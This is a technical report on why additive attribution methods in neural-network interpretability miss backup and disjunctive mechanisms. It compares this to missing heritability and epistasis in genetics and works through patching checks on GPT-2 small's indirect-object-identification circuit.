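# How additive attribution methods miss disjunctive mechanisms in neural networks, and how to check for them

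## Additive scores, interactions and missing heritability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of it relies on attribution, in which a researcher scores each part's contribution to some behaviour and treats the behaviour as the sum of the scores. This is sound when the parts act independently, but often they do not. Geneticists had a similar problem about two decades ago, when the measured effects of single gene variants added up to much less than the heritability of the traits they were studying.

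In the simplest case, either of two parts, A and B, is enough to produce an output. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other still produces the output, but removing both destroys it. Scores that measure the effect of removing each part alone are therefore zero for both, even though the output depends on having at least one of them.

Real networks come close to this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that mention two people and end where one of their names should follow. Three attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) help to write the correct name. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one starts at 2.57, and removing all three heads shifts it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with those eight does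 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found a more extreme case in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Zeroing one row of weights raised the model's loss by 0.0218, zeroing another raised it by 0.0064, and zeroing both raised it by 2.04.

### What the methods add up

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can change on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron or a row of weights. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with a mean, or with its value on another input. The choice of replacement matters because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, zero isn't necessarily a neutral state for a network.

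Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted input into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary, while denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output at the starting point. This estimate is linear in the change in activation and takes much less compute than activation patching.

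Two other common tools, linear probes and sparse dictionaries, also use sums. A linear probe predicts a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a weighted sum of activations. A sparse dictionary reconstructs an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. This sum describes the activation rather than the output, and it becomes an additive account of behaviour only when someone scores the directions separately and adds up the scores.

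All these accounts rely on an additive model, in which each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. Where that model fails, methods that seem to measure the same thing can disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases patching any single component flips a decision but ablating any single one does not. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports gaps of 0.224 to 0.852 between patching and ablation effects on all five instances tested in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters.

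### Four ways for two components to combine

An OR mechanism works if either component is present, an AND only if both are, and an XOR only if exactly one is. A mixture is a behaviour that different mechanisms produce on different inputs. In the table's mixture, A handles half the inputs and B the other half, and its figures are averages over inputs. Damage is the drop in output relative to the intact network.

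| | OR | AND | XOR | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, both present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output, A ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output, B ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from A alone | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Damage from B alone | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Damage from both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair interaction | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |

The last row is the damage from ablating both components minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone:

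I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

The interaction is positive when components can substitute for each other and negative when they only work together. For the two DNABERT-2 rows it is 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118, nearly all of the joint effect.

The OR and the mixture are both disjunctive mechanisms, meaning that any of several routes is enough, but the pair interaction detects only the OR. In the mixture, the interaction is zero on every input. A's score of 0.5 in the mixture is also wrong for every input, because A is indispensable for half of them and irrelevant to the rest.

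The sign of an interaction also doesn't identify the mechanism on its own. XOR and backup both give a positive interaction, though they work quite differently. Tzanakakis and colleagues also found a pair of rows in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small text model, where ablating one raised the loss by 287.2%, ablating the other raised it by 2.2%, and ablating both raised it by only 2.1%. The interaction is strongly negative, as it would be for an AND, but this isn't an AND, because ablating the second row undoes nearly all the harm of ablating the first. They don't propose a mechanism.

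Conventions differ between papers, so readers should check the sign before comparing numbers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines a "cross-interaction" between two components that has the same sign as the formula above. It also defines an interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it, which is negative for an OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses AND and OR as this report does and calls the purely additive case an ADDER.

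### Heritability and the part that went missing

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation across a population that genetic differences account for. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects. It is V_A / V_P, where V_P is the trait's total variance and V_A is the part due to variants that each add a fixed amount. Broad-sense heritability counts all genetic effects, including interactions between variants, which geneticists call epistasis.

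A genome-wide association study (GWAS) reads genetic variants in many people and tests each one for association with a trait. Most traits involve many places in the genome, as *Beyond Mendel* recounts, and researchers add up the separate effects. The totals were disappointingly low, and *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, puts typical heritabilities at 20–30% from GWAS, compared with 50–60% from twin studies.

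Geneticists have used "missing heritability" for two different gaps, which *The Quantitative Genetics of Human Disease* (Jodeiry, Bass and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. The first is between the variance explained by the variants identified so far and the total additive variance. For height, a study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 associated variants, which explain 40% of the variance, while family-based estimates put heritability at 80%. The paper attributes this kind of gap largely to limited samples and unmeasured rare variants. The second is between the higher heritability estimates from close relatives and the lower ones from nearly unrelated people, which the paper treats as strong evidence of interaction. However, according to *Considerations in the search for epistasis* (Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues, 2024), searches for interactions have so far largely failed to recover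 the missing heritability.

Whole-genome sequencing has since accounted for much of the missing heritability with additive effects. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (*Nature*, 2026), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues analysed about 40 million variants in 347,630 people from the UK Biobank. Across 34 traits, sequenced variants captured on average 88% of the narrow-sense heritability estimated from relatives in the same cohort. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare variants (carried on between 0.01% and 1% of chromosomes) contributed 20. The sequencing and family estimates did not differ significantly for 15 traits, but for telomere length sequencing captured only about a third of the family estimate. The remaining 12% might come from still rarer variants, long structural changes, gaps in the reference genome or non-additive effects,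 and Wainschtein and colleagues do not determine how much each contributes.

Both sides of the missing heritability debate accept this result but disagree about what it means, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*. The benchmark was estimates from relatives in the Biobank, which are lower than those from twins. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that the twin estimates were simply inflated. Three methods on three datasets agree on a narrow-sense heritability of about 30%, and one of them, which compares siblings, should have given a higher estimate if interactions were large. This counts against Jodeiry and colleagues, but not decisively, because the traits in the sibling study mostly did not overlap with those in the study it agrees with, and the sibling estimates for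 body-mass index are higher.

Attribution scores can fail to add up to the whole because components interact, or because many small additive contributions haven't been measured yet. The second explanation turned out to account for most of the missing heritability in human genetics, so a shortfall alone is not enough to infer interaction.

### Mechanistic and statistical epistasis

In mechanistic epistasis, the effect of one part of a causal process depends on the state of another. Statistical epistasis is the variance that remains after fitting the best additive model to a population. A system can have a lot of mechanistic epistasis but little statistical epistasis.

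An additive model can explain most of the variance in the output of the OR, even though ablating either component alone from the intact network has no effect. An ablation mask specifies which components a run keeps and which it ablates. Suppose the four possible masks for A and B are equally likely. The outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with variance 0.1875. The best additive fit is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each component present, which predicts 1.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the unexplained variance is 0.0625, a third of the total. The additive share, the fraction of variance that the best additive model explains, is therefore two-thirds.

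The AND gives the same additive share and the same scores of 0.5 and 0.5. So do the mixture's averaged outputs as far as the scores go, with an additive share of 100%. Someone who sees only the fitted scores cannot tell backups from parts that need each other, or either of them from parts that serve different inputs. Only XOR, with scores of zero and an additive share of zero, gives itself away. (These shares hold for even odds of ablation, and they move as the odds do.)

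Much the same happens across a whole genome. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, another post on The Infinitesimal, describes simulated traits built only from pairwise interactions. When the variants involved spanned the full range of frequencies, narrow-sense heritability still recovered more than 80% of the interaction effects. Biology can therefore be full of interacting parts even when statistical scans for epistasis detect almost nothing. Balvert and colleagues reach the same conclusion from twin data, where an additive model fits 69% of traits but that fit does not rule out underlying interactions. Yeast screens, in which biologists can knock out combinations of genes, do show such interactions.

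Which kind matters depends on the use. An additive model with a high share is good enough to predict a trait in people from the same population, but it may not be good enough to guide an intervention. The same post simulates editing out, person by person, the variant with the largest trait-raising effect. In traits with a lot of statistical epistasis, the edit often raised the trait further, whereas in traits whose interactions looked mostly additive, the edits generally worked as expected. The second result is reassuring, but it averages over many small effects. With two components and an OR, the additive share is two-thirds, yet ablating the component with a score of 0.5 does nothing.

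### How far the analogy holds

The same mathematics applies exactly to genetic variants and network components when each is either on or off. Any function of such parts can be written as a polynomial with one coefficient for each subset of them. Let a and b equal 1 when A and B are ablated and 0 otherwise. The damage is then ab for the OR, a + b − ab for the AND, and −a − b + 2ab for the XOR, and the coefficient of ab is the pair interaction. Balvert and colleagues write a trait as a polynomial in its variants, and Gong and colleagues expand ablation damage over subsets of heads in the same way. Most human variants take three values, however, because people carry two copies of most genes. Both fields also have many possible interactions to measure. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, before counting triples.

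The analogy does not extend to what an investigator can do. Human geneticists can study only the combinations of variants that people happen to carry. If two independent variants each occur in one person in a hundred, only one in ten thousand has both. Environmental differences can also correlate with ancestry. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their estimates for educational attainment and fluid intelligence were inflated until they corrected for where in the United Kingdom people were born.

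Researchers can test any mask on any input, as often as their compute allows, and the measurements have no noise. When the cancelling pair in SmolLM2 looked like a possible bug, Tzanakakis and colleagues remeasured all six conditions with separate code and reproduced every value exactly. On a fixed input, the mask completely determines the output, so there is no environmental variance to subtract. The counterpart of broad-sense heritability is therefore 1, and everything the best additive model leaves unexplained is interaction.

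When analysts ablate an attention head, they have to choose what replaces it and how often it is missing, because a network has no natural alternative or frequency to use. In genetics, the alternative to a gene variant is another version that people carry, and the population determines how common each version is.

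## Choosing the baseline: how it decides what looks additive

The OR in the last section had an additive share of two-thirds because all four ablation masks were equally likely. If each component is present nine times in ten, the share drops to 18%, and if each is present one time in ten, it rises to 95%. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, so how additive it is depends on the chosen distribution of inputs or ablations.

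### Splitting the variance

The additive share is the fraction of the output's variance that comes from the main effects in a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). This decomposition writes the output as a constant, plus a main effect for each component, plus a term for each pair, triple and larger set of components. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines the term for a given set by averaging the output over the states of all components outside the set, then subtracting the terms for every smaller set inside it. If components are present or absent independently, the terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the output.

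The AND is the easiest case. Its output is xy, where x is 1 when A is present and 0 when A is ablated, and y is defined the same way for B. A and B are each present independently with probability p.

- The constant is the average output, p².
- For a given x the average output is px, so A's main effect is p(x − p). Since x has variance p(1 − p), this effect has variance p³(1 − p). B's is the same.
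- The pair term is what remains: xy − p² − p(x − p) − p(y − p) = (x − p)(y − p). Its variance is p²(1 − p)².

Dividing the two main effects by the total gives

additive share of an AND = 2p³(1 − p) / [2p³(1 − p) + p²(1 − p)²] = 2p / (1 + p).

An OR fails only when both components are missing, so it is an AND with presence and absence swapped. Replacing p with 1 − p in the formula for the AND gives 2(1 − p) / (2 − p) for the OR. For the XOR, whose output is x + y − 2xy, the derivation used for the AND gives (1 − 2p)² / [(1 − 2p)² + 2p(1 − p)].

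The table also lists each component's score, which is its coefficient in the best additive fit. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows that this coefficient is the average change in output from adding the component when each of the others is present with its stated probability.

| Probability that each component is present | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
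|---|---|---|---|
| OR: additive share | 95% | 67% | 18% |
| OR: score of each component (1 − p) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| AND: additive share | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| AND: score of each component (p) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| XOR: additive share | 78% | 0% | 78% |
| XOR: score of each component (1 − 2p) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

An additive model fits larger groups of backups less well. For an OR of k components, the share of variance it explains is kp(1 − p)^(k−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^k]. With eight components at p = 0.5, this is 8/255, or about 3%. Adding a term for every pair raises the explained variance only to 36/255, about 14%, because the output fails in one mask out of 256 and low-order terms cannot isolate that mask. At p = 0.1, the additive model explains 67% of the variance for the same eight-way OR.

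### The same formulas in genetics

In genetics, the frequency p of a variant in the population corresponds to the probability that a mask keeps a component, so the ablation rate is 1 − p. The match is exact for a dominant variant, where one copy is enough to produce the trait, so a person's two copies form an OR. For this case, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, derive a ratio of additive to non-additive variance of 2(1 − p) to p, the same as in the OR formula. They also treat a trait for which one dominant copy at any of L places in the genome is enough. When p is one-half, the additive share of its variance is 2L / (2^(2L) − 1). With four places, there are eight copies and the share is 8/255, the same as for the eight-way OR.

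A product of two variants needs one more step, because each variant now counts as 0, 1 or 2. For any two independent quantities X and Y with the same mean μ and variance σ²,

XY = μ² + μ(X − μ) + μ(Y − μ) + (X − μ)(Y − μ).

The main effects have variance 2μ²σ² and the last term has variance σ⁴, so the additive share is 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²). With two copies at frequency p, the mean is 2p and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so the share is 4p / (4p + 1 − p). This is 17% at a frequency of 5% and 80% at 50%, as *Beneath the surface of the sum* reports for such a trait.

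Interactions among rare variants are usually hard to notice in a population, because the frequencies that make the additive share low also make the total variance low. With effect sizes held fixed, the product above has more than a hundred times as much variance at 50% as at 5%. Hill and colleagues sum over many variants, using the U-shaped distribution of frequencies expected when variants arise by mutation and drift without selection. In a population of 1,000, even a trait built entirely from XOR-like pairs then has an additive share of 92%, although that share would be zero if every variant had a frequency of one-half.

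Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, object to reading such figures as evidence about how genes act. They argue that the additive part is large because the regression lets it explain as much variance as it can before other terms enter. When they fitted dominance terms first, or products of randomly paired variants first, those terms explained at least as much variance in human height data as the additive terms had. The two-component case shows why, since at p = 0.5 the sum x + y and an OR each explain two-thirds of the other's variance.

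All of this assumes that A and B vary independently. If masks always kept or ablated them together, the OR, the AND and a single component acting alone would all give the same outputs, and an additive model would fit each perfectly. If A and B are only partly dependent, the terms are correlated and the variance no longer splits into separate shares. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a unique decomposition for dependent variables, but its terms are only "hierarchically orthogonal", so a pair term can still correlate with the term for a different pair. An experimenter who draws masks at random gets independence by design, but activations on natural text usually aren't independent, and neither are neighbouring gene variants, which people tend to inherit together.

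### Measuring from a corner

Ablating one component of an intact model (noising, in the last section) measures its effect at p = 1, where everything else is present. Each part of an AND then scores 1, but each part of an OR scores 0, so the method misses the OR. Restoring one component of a fully corrupted model (denoising) measures its effect at p = 0, where it misses the AND and gives each part of the OR a score of 1. This difference also explains the mismatch between patching and ablation in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, where several components each carry enough signal to flip the decision.

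A corner is a legitimate baseline. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) treats it as the special case where the reference distribution contains a single point, and shows that the ordinary ANOVA is an average over many such baselines. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* shows that descriptions with and without a reference point are exactly equivalent, so choosing a corner loses no information if every combination is measured. The choice becomes a problem when an analyst keeps only the single-component scores.

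*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) analyses binding strengths for all eight combinations of three mutations, two in a protein and one in the molecule it binds. When the protein is unmutated, the mutation in its binding partner weakens binding by 2.22 kcal/mol. When the protein has one of its two mutations, the same change in the partner strengthens binding by 1.54 kcal/mol. Averaged over all four versions of the protein, it strengthens binding by about 0.4 kcal/mol, so by that measure it hardly matters. An engineer working with the unmutated protein needs the 2.22 figure, while a biologist asking what the mutation does across related proteins would do better with the average.

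With three or more components, pair interactions also depend on the baseline. Marichal and Mathonet work through a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least two of three components are present. In the sign convention used here, the average interaction between any two is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the third is present. If the third is always present, either of the other two is enough, so they back each other up and their interaction is +1. If the third is never present, both of the others are necessary and their interaction is −1. At p = 0.5 the average is zero, so a search for interacting pairs finds nothing.

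### Between the corners

Random masks let an analyst choose a point between the two extremes. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablate thousands of random sets of components and fit an additive model to the outputs by linear regression, separately for each input. They then test the additive model on masks not used in the fit. For ResNet-50, an image classifier which they divide into 22,720 components, the predictions correlated with the true outputs at 0.65 when 5% of components were ablated, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one component at a time. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.83 with 5% ablated and 0.89 with 1%.

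A correlation of 0.65 means that the additive model explains roughly 42% of the variance, and 0.89 means roughly 79%. The second figure is high, but we can infer little about backups from it, because at p = 0.95 both halves of a two-way OR are missing in only one mask in 400. The OR therefore contributes only about 1/35 as much variance as an AND. A network that adds the outputs of one OR and one AND on separate components would have an additive share of 95% at p = 0.95 and 67% at p = 0.5.

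Ablating half of the components would expose the OR, but it would usually break the model. Shah and colleagues found that ablating just 15% substantially reduced the accuracy of their ResNets, though not that of a vision transformer, and they chose rates at which the ablated models still resembled the originals. Poelwijk and colleagues have the same concern about proteins, because most random combinations of mutations don't function, and averages over them reveal little about the ones that do. There is probably no single right rate, so it is more informative to fit at two or three rates and compare the scores. The score of an OR component rises with the ablation rate, while that of an AND component falls.

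### What mean-centring does to a product

Networks often multiply activations, for instance when one component controls how strongly another's signal passes through. Suppose the output is uv, both activations equal 3 on some input, and both have a mean of 2 over a reference set. Replacing either activation with zero lowers the output by 9, and so does replacing both, so the pair interaction is 9 − (9 + 9) = −9. For the same input and mechanism, replacing one activation with its mean lowers the output by 3 and replacing both lowers it by 5, so the interaction is 5 − (3 + 3) = −1.

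The general rule follows from a calculation by Fumagalli and colleagues. For the product uv, with baseline b for u and c for v, moving u away from its baseline contributes c(u − b), moving v contributes b(v − c), and their interaction contributes (u − b)(v − c). When both baselines are zero, the whole product is interaction. With the mean as baseline, 4 of the 5 units in the example are additive.

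Mean ablation can also give an average score of zero to a component that matters on almost every input. The damage from replacing u with its mean μ is (u − μ)v, which averages to zero over inputs on which u and v vary independently. Averaging the absolute value of the damage avoids this cancellation.

If the mechanism itself is centred, so that the output is (u − μ)(v − μ) with each activation measured from its own mean, its additive share is zero under any independent distribution, because averaging over either factor gives zero. *Beneath the surface of the sum* sets this model aside for genetics because no biological force centres variants on their population mean. That objection is weaker for networks, since an activation, unlike a count of copies, can be positive on some inputs and negative on others. By contrast, centring the predictors in a regression with a product term changes only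 the coefficients and leaves the predictions identical. When such a regression is fitted to an AND, the main coefficients are 0 with uncentred predictors and p with centred ones.

### What to write down first

Before computing attributions, an analyst should record the choices that determine the baseline. Kousar and Zia (2026) note in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* that studies often leave several of these choices implicit.

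The first thing to record is the input set, because p can also be the frequency of a cue in the data. If a network responds to either of two independent cues and each occurs in 10% of texts, an additive model explains 95% of the variance. If each cue occurs in half of the texts, as in a balanced test set, it explains 67%. The record should also include whether the scores are for single inputs or averages over them. If either of two components is enough on half of the inputs and both are needed on the rest, the average output is 1 with both components, 0.5 with either one alone and 0 with neither, which is perfectly additive.

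The counterfactual is the altered input that supplies the corrupted activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a component's interaction with everything that bypasses it is at most the product of how far the counterfactual moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the network is between them. A counterfactual that barely changes the input will therefore make almost any smooth mechanism look additive (the next section gives measurements). The MIB benchmark for locating circuits, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes, fixes one counterfactual per example so that results are comparable.

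The next choice is the replacement value. Besides the options in the last section, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss. A mean needs its reference set stated as well, because *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a known GPT-2 circuit seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour better as the mean was taken over more prompts. It also helps to check whether the damage comes from losing what the component computed or from the disturbance itself. Kousar and Zia replaced blocks of an image classifier with their means, then repeated the test with disturbances of the same size but with the channels shuffled. In their smallest model, the damage in the two tests differed on average by between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the small loss came from disturbing the network at that point,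 whatever the block had computed.

The record should also give the ablation rate or the state the measurement starts from, such as the intact model. It should name the output measure too, because effects that add on one scale can interact on another. A short description is enough. For one set of ablations on GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the counterfactual. Starting from the intact model, they replaced each head at every position with its value on that counterfactual and measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names.

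## Checking activation patching for backups and dependencies

Once the baseline is chosen, the easiest way to check for interactions is to patch each component in both directions and compare the two scores. Noising starts from the intact model and denoising starts from the fully corrupted one, so a component whose effect doesn't depend on the others gets the same score in both. Most studies run only noising, so they can't make this comparison.

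### Running both directions

The check needs pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two. For example, the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the corrupted version repeats Mary instead of John, patching finds components that track which name is the answer. If it uses three unrelated names, patching also finds components that detect the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a circuit. Wide changes also suit a check for interactions, which stay hidden when the prompts are very similar.

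Write a for the clean input and a′ for the corrupted one. The steps for each pair are then:

1. Run the model on both prompts, save the activations, and record the outputs Y(a) and Y(a′).
2. For each component M, run the clean prompt with M's corrupted activation, which gives Y(a, M(a′)). The noising effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
3. Run the corrupted prompt with M's clean activation, which gives Y(a′, M(a)). The denoising effect is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
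4. Average each effect over the pairs, rank the components by each, and subtract the denoising effect from the noising effect.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 290 runs per pair. The table shows the result for component A when the clean run has both A and B and the corrupted run has neither.

| | OR | AND | XOR | Two separate contributions of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
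| Corrupted output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Denoising effect of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noising minus denoising | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

A negative difference suggests that something else can replace the component, and a positive one suggests that the component depends on something else. In real networks the differences are rarely this clear. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backups compensated for about 70% of a lost component's contribution, so noising still detected the other 30%.

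The XOR column requires a pair of prompts that changes both components, which leaves the XOR's output the same. Researchers normally choose prompts with different answers. Any pair that changes the output of an XOR changes exactly one of its two components, so patching that component has the same effect in both directions and patching the other has none. The XOR then looks like a single independent component. To detect it, an analyst needs some pairs in which two cues change and the answer stays the same.

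Patching in both directions can still miss some mechanisms. In the last section's majority vote, removing one component from the intact model doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring one to the corrupted model, so all three components score zero both ways. B and C also score zero both ways if the output needs A together with either B or C. A low score in both directions is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

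High denoising scores also need careful interpretation, because a late component's clean activation already reflects the computation of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation recovers the answer, so denoising finds only the neuron, while noising also finds the head and the representations of both words.

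### What the difference measures

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between the two scores with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing a treatment's effect among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. Here the treatment is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. One route runs through the component and the other through its bypass, which is everything that carries information around the component. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because each layer adds its output to a running total (the residual stream) that also contains the outputs of earlier layers.

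The denoising effect is the "pure" effect, because only the component changes and the bypass keeps its corrupted value. The noising effect includes an interaction term as well:

noising effect = pure effect + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND. These are the values in the last row of the table, so anyone who has run both directions already has INT.

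INT has the opposite sign to the pair interaction, so a backup gives a negative INT but a positive pair interaction. From here on, "INT" is used only for a component and its whole bypass, and "pair interaction" only for two named components or groups.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The Mary and John sentence is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the person who receives something. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced GPT-2 small's performance on it to 26 attention heads. A label such as L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. Their account of the main groups runs roughly in the order in which the heads act:

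- Duplicate token heads detect that John has appeared before and pass on where. Induction heads do the same job with the help of previous token heads, which record at each word what came just before it.
- S-Inhibition heads (S is the subject, here John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from John.
- Name mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.
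- Negative name mover heads write against the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56. To check that they had found all the name movers, they ablated the three they knew of. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, as in the first section's example. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the output after the ablation and called them backup name movers, though only four behaved much like the originals. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

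The circuit is useful for testing attribution methods because Wang and colleagues found its backups by removing a whole group of heads, without relying on scores for individual heads.

### Where the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads in both directions on the prompt pairs from the end of the last section, whose corrupted versions use unrelated names. These are some of the scores, in units of logit difference, with ranks in brackets.

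| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
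| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising hides most of the contribution of L9H9, the strongest name mover. It is more misleading for L9H6, another of the three name movers, because a researcher who looked only at noising would conclude that this head damages the answer. The four backups that resemble name movers rank 4–12 under denoising but 15–128 under noising.

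Ranking by the pure effect fails in the opposite way. Noising puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, which is the size of the published circuit. Denoising puts only L5H5 there, and the lowest of the nine ranks 139th. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads leaves the rest of the chain without the information it depends on. It therefore seems sensible to keep any component that ranks high on either list, and to look for what it interacts with if its two scores differ widely.

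Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.509. This depends heavily on the prompts:

| Task and model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small (one word changes between singular and plural) | 0.996 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small, same names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small (completing a range of years) | 0.513 |
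| IOI, GPT-2 small, unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium, unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small show that close agreement can be misleading. Both use the same model and task, but swapping the names changes less than replacing them with unrelated ones, so INT nearly disappears. With swapped names, noising would also leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. An analyst who sees high agreement should repeat the check with a larger change before concluding that the components act independently.

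Agreement on artificial test models is even less informative, because a method can do very well on them without being tested on a backup. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers test circuit-finding methods on its models because they know the right answer in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these programs and found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99 of them. Tracr stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it uses. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts.

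### Why faithful circuits can omit backups

A circuit is the set of components and connections that a researcher thinks produce a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. In this test, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful even if it leaves out a backup. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical routes joined by an OR, where a circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. They therefore added a completeness test, in which the researcher removes the same subset of components from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. In the example, removing the known route leaves the circuit empty, while the full model still works through the other route.

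The circuit's 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so "Interpretability in the Wild" sampled them. Removing random subsets or whole head groups from both the circuit and the model revealed only small gaps between the two. But a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was clearly incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backups or negative name movers was about as faithful, but removing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

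Chen and colleagues trace incompleteness to OR gates. They classify the connections (edges) that run into each receiving component as AND, OR or ADDER, and work out which edges each of three kinds of search can recover.

| Search method | Noising recovers | Denoising recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, such as ACDC | All AND edges, one edge per OR | One edge per AND, all OR edges |
| Linear estimation, such as EAP | All AND edges, no OR edges | No AND edges, all OR edges |
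| Learned masks, such as EdgePruning | All AND edges, one edge per OR | One edge per AND, all OR edges |

Every method recovers the ADDER edges in both directions. Greedy search finds one edge of an OR because it removes edges one at a time and doesn't put them back. Removing the first edge has no effect, so the search discards it, and the second edge then becomes necessary. The search order determines which edge remains. A learned mask also keeps one edge, since dropping both would ruin the output and keeping both would make the circuit larger than necessary. Linear estimation scores each edge with all the others intact, so every edge of an OR looks useless.

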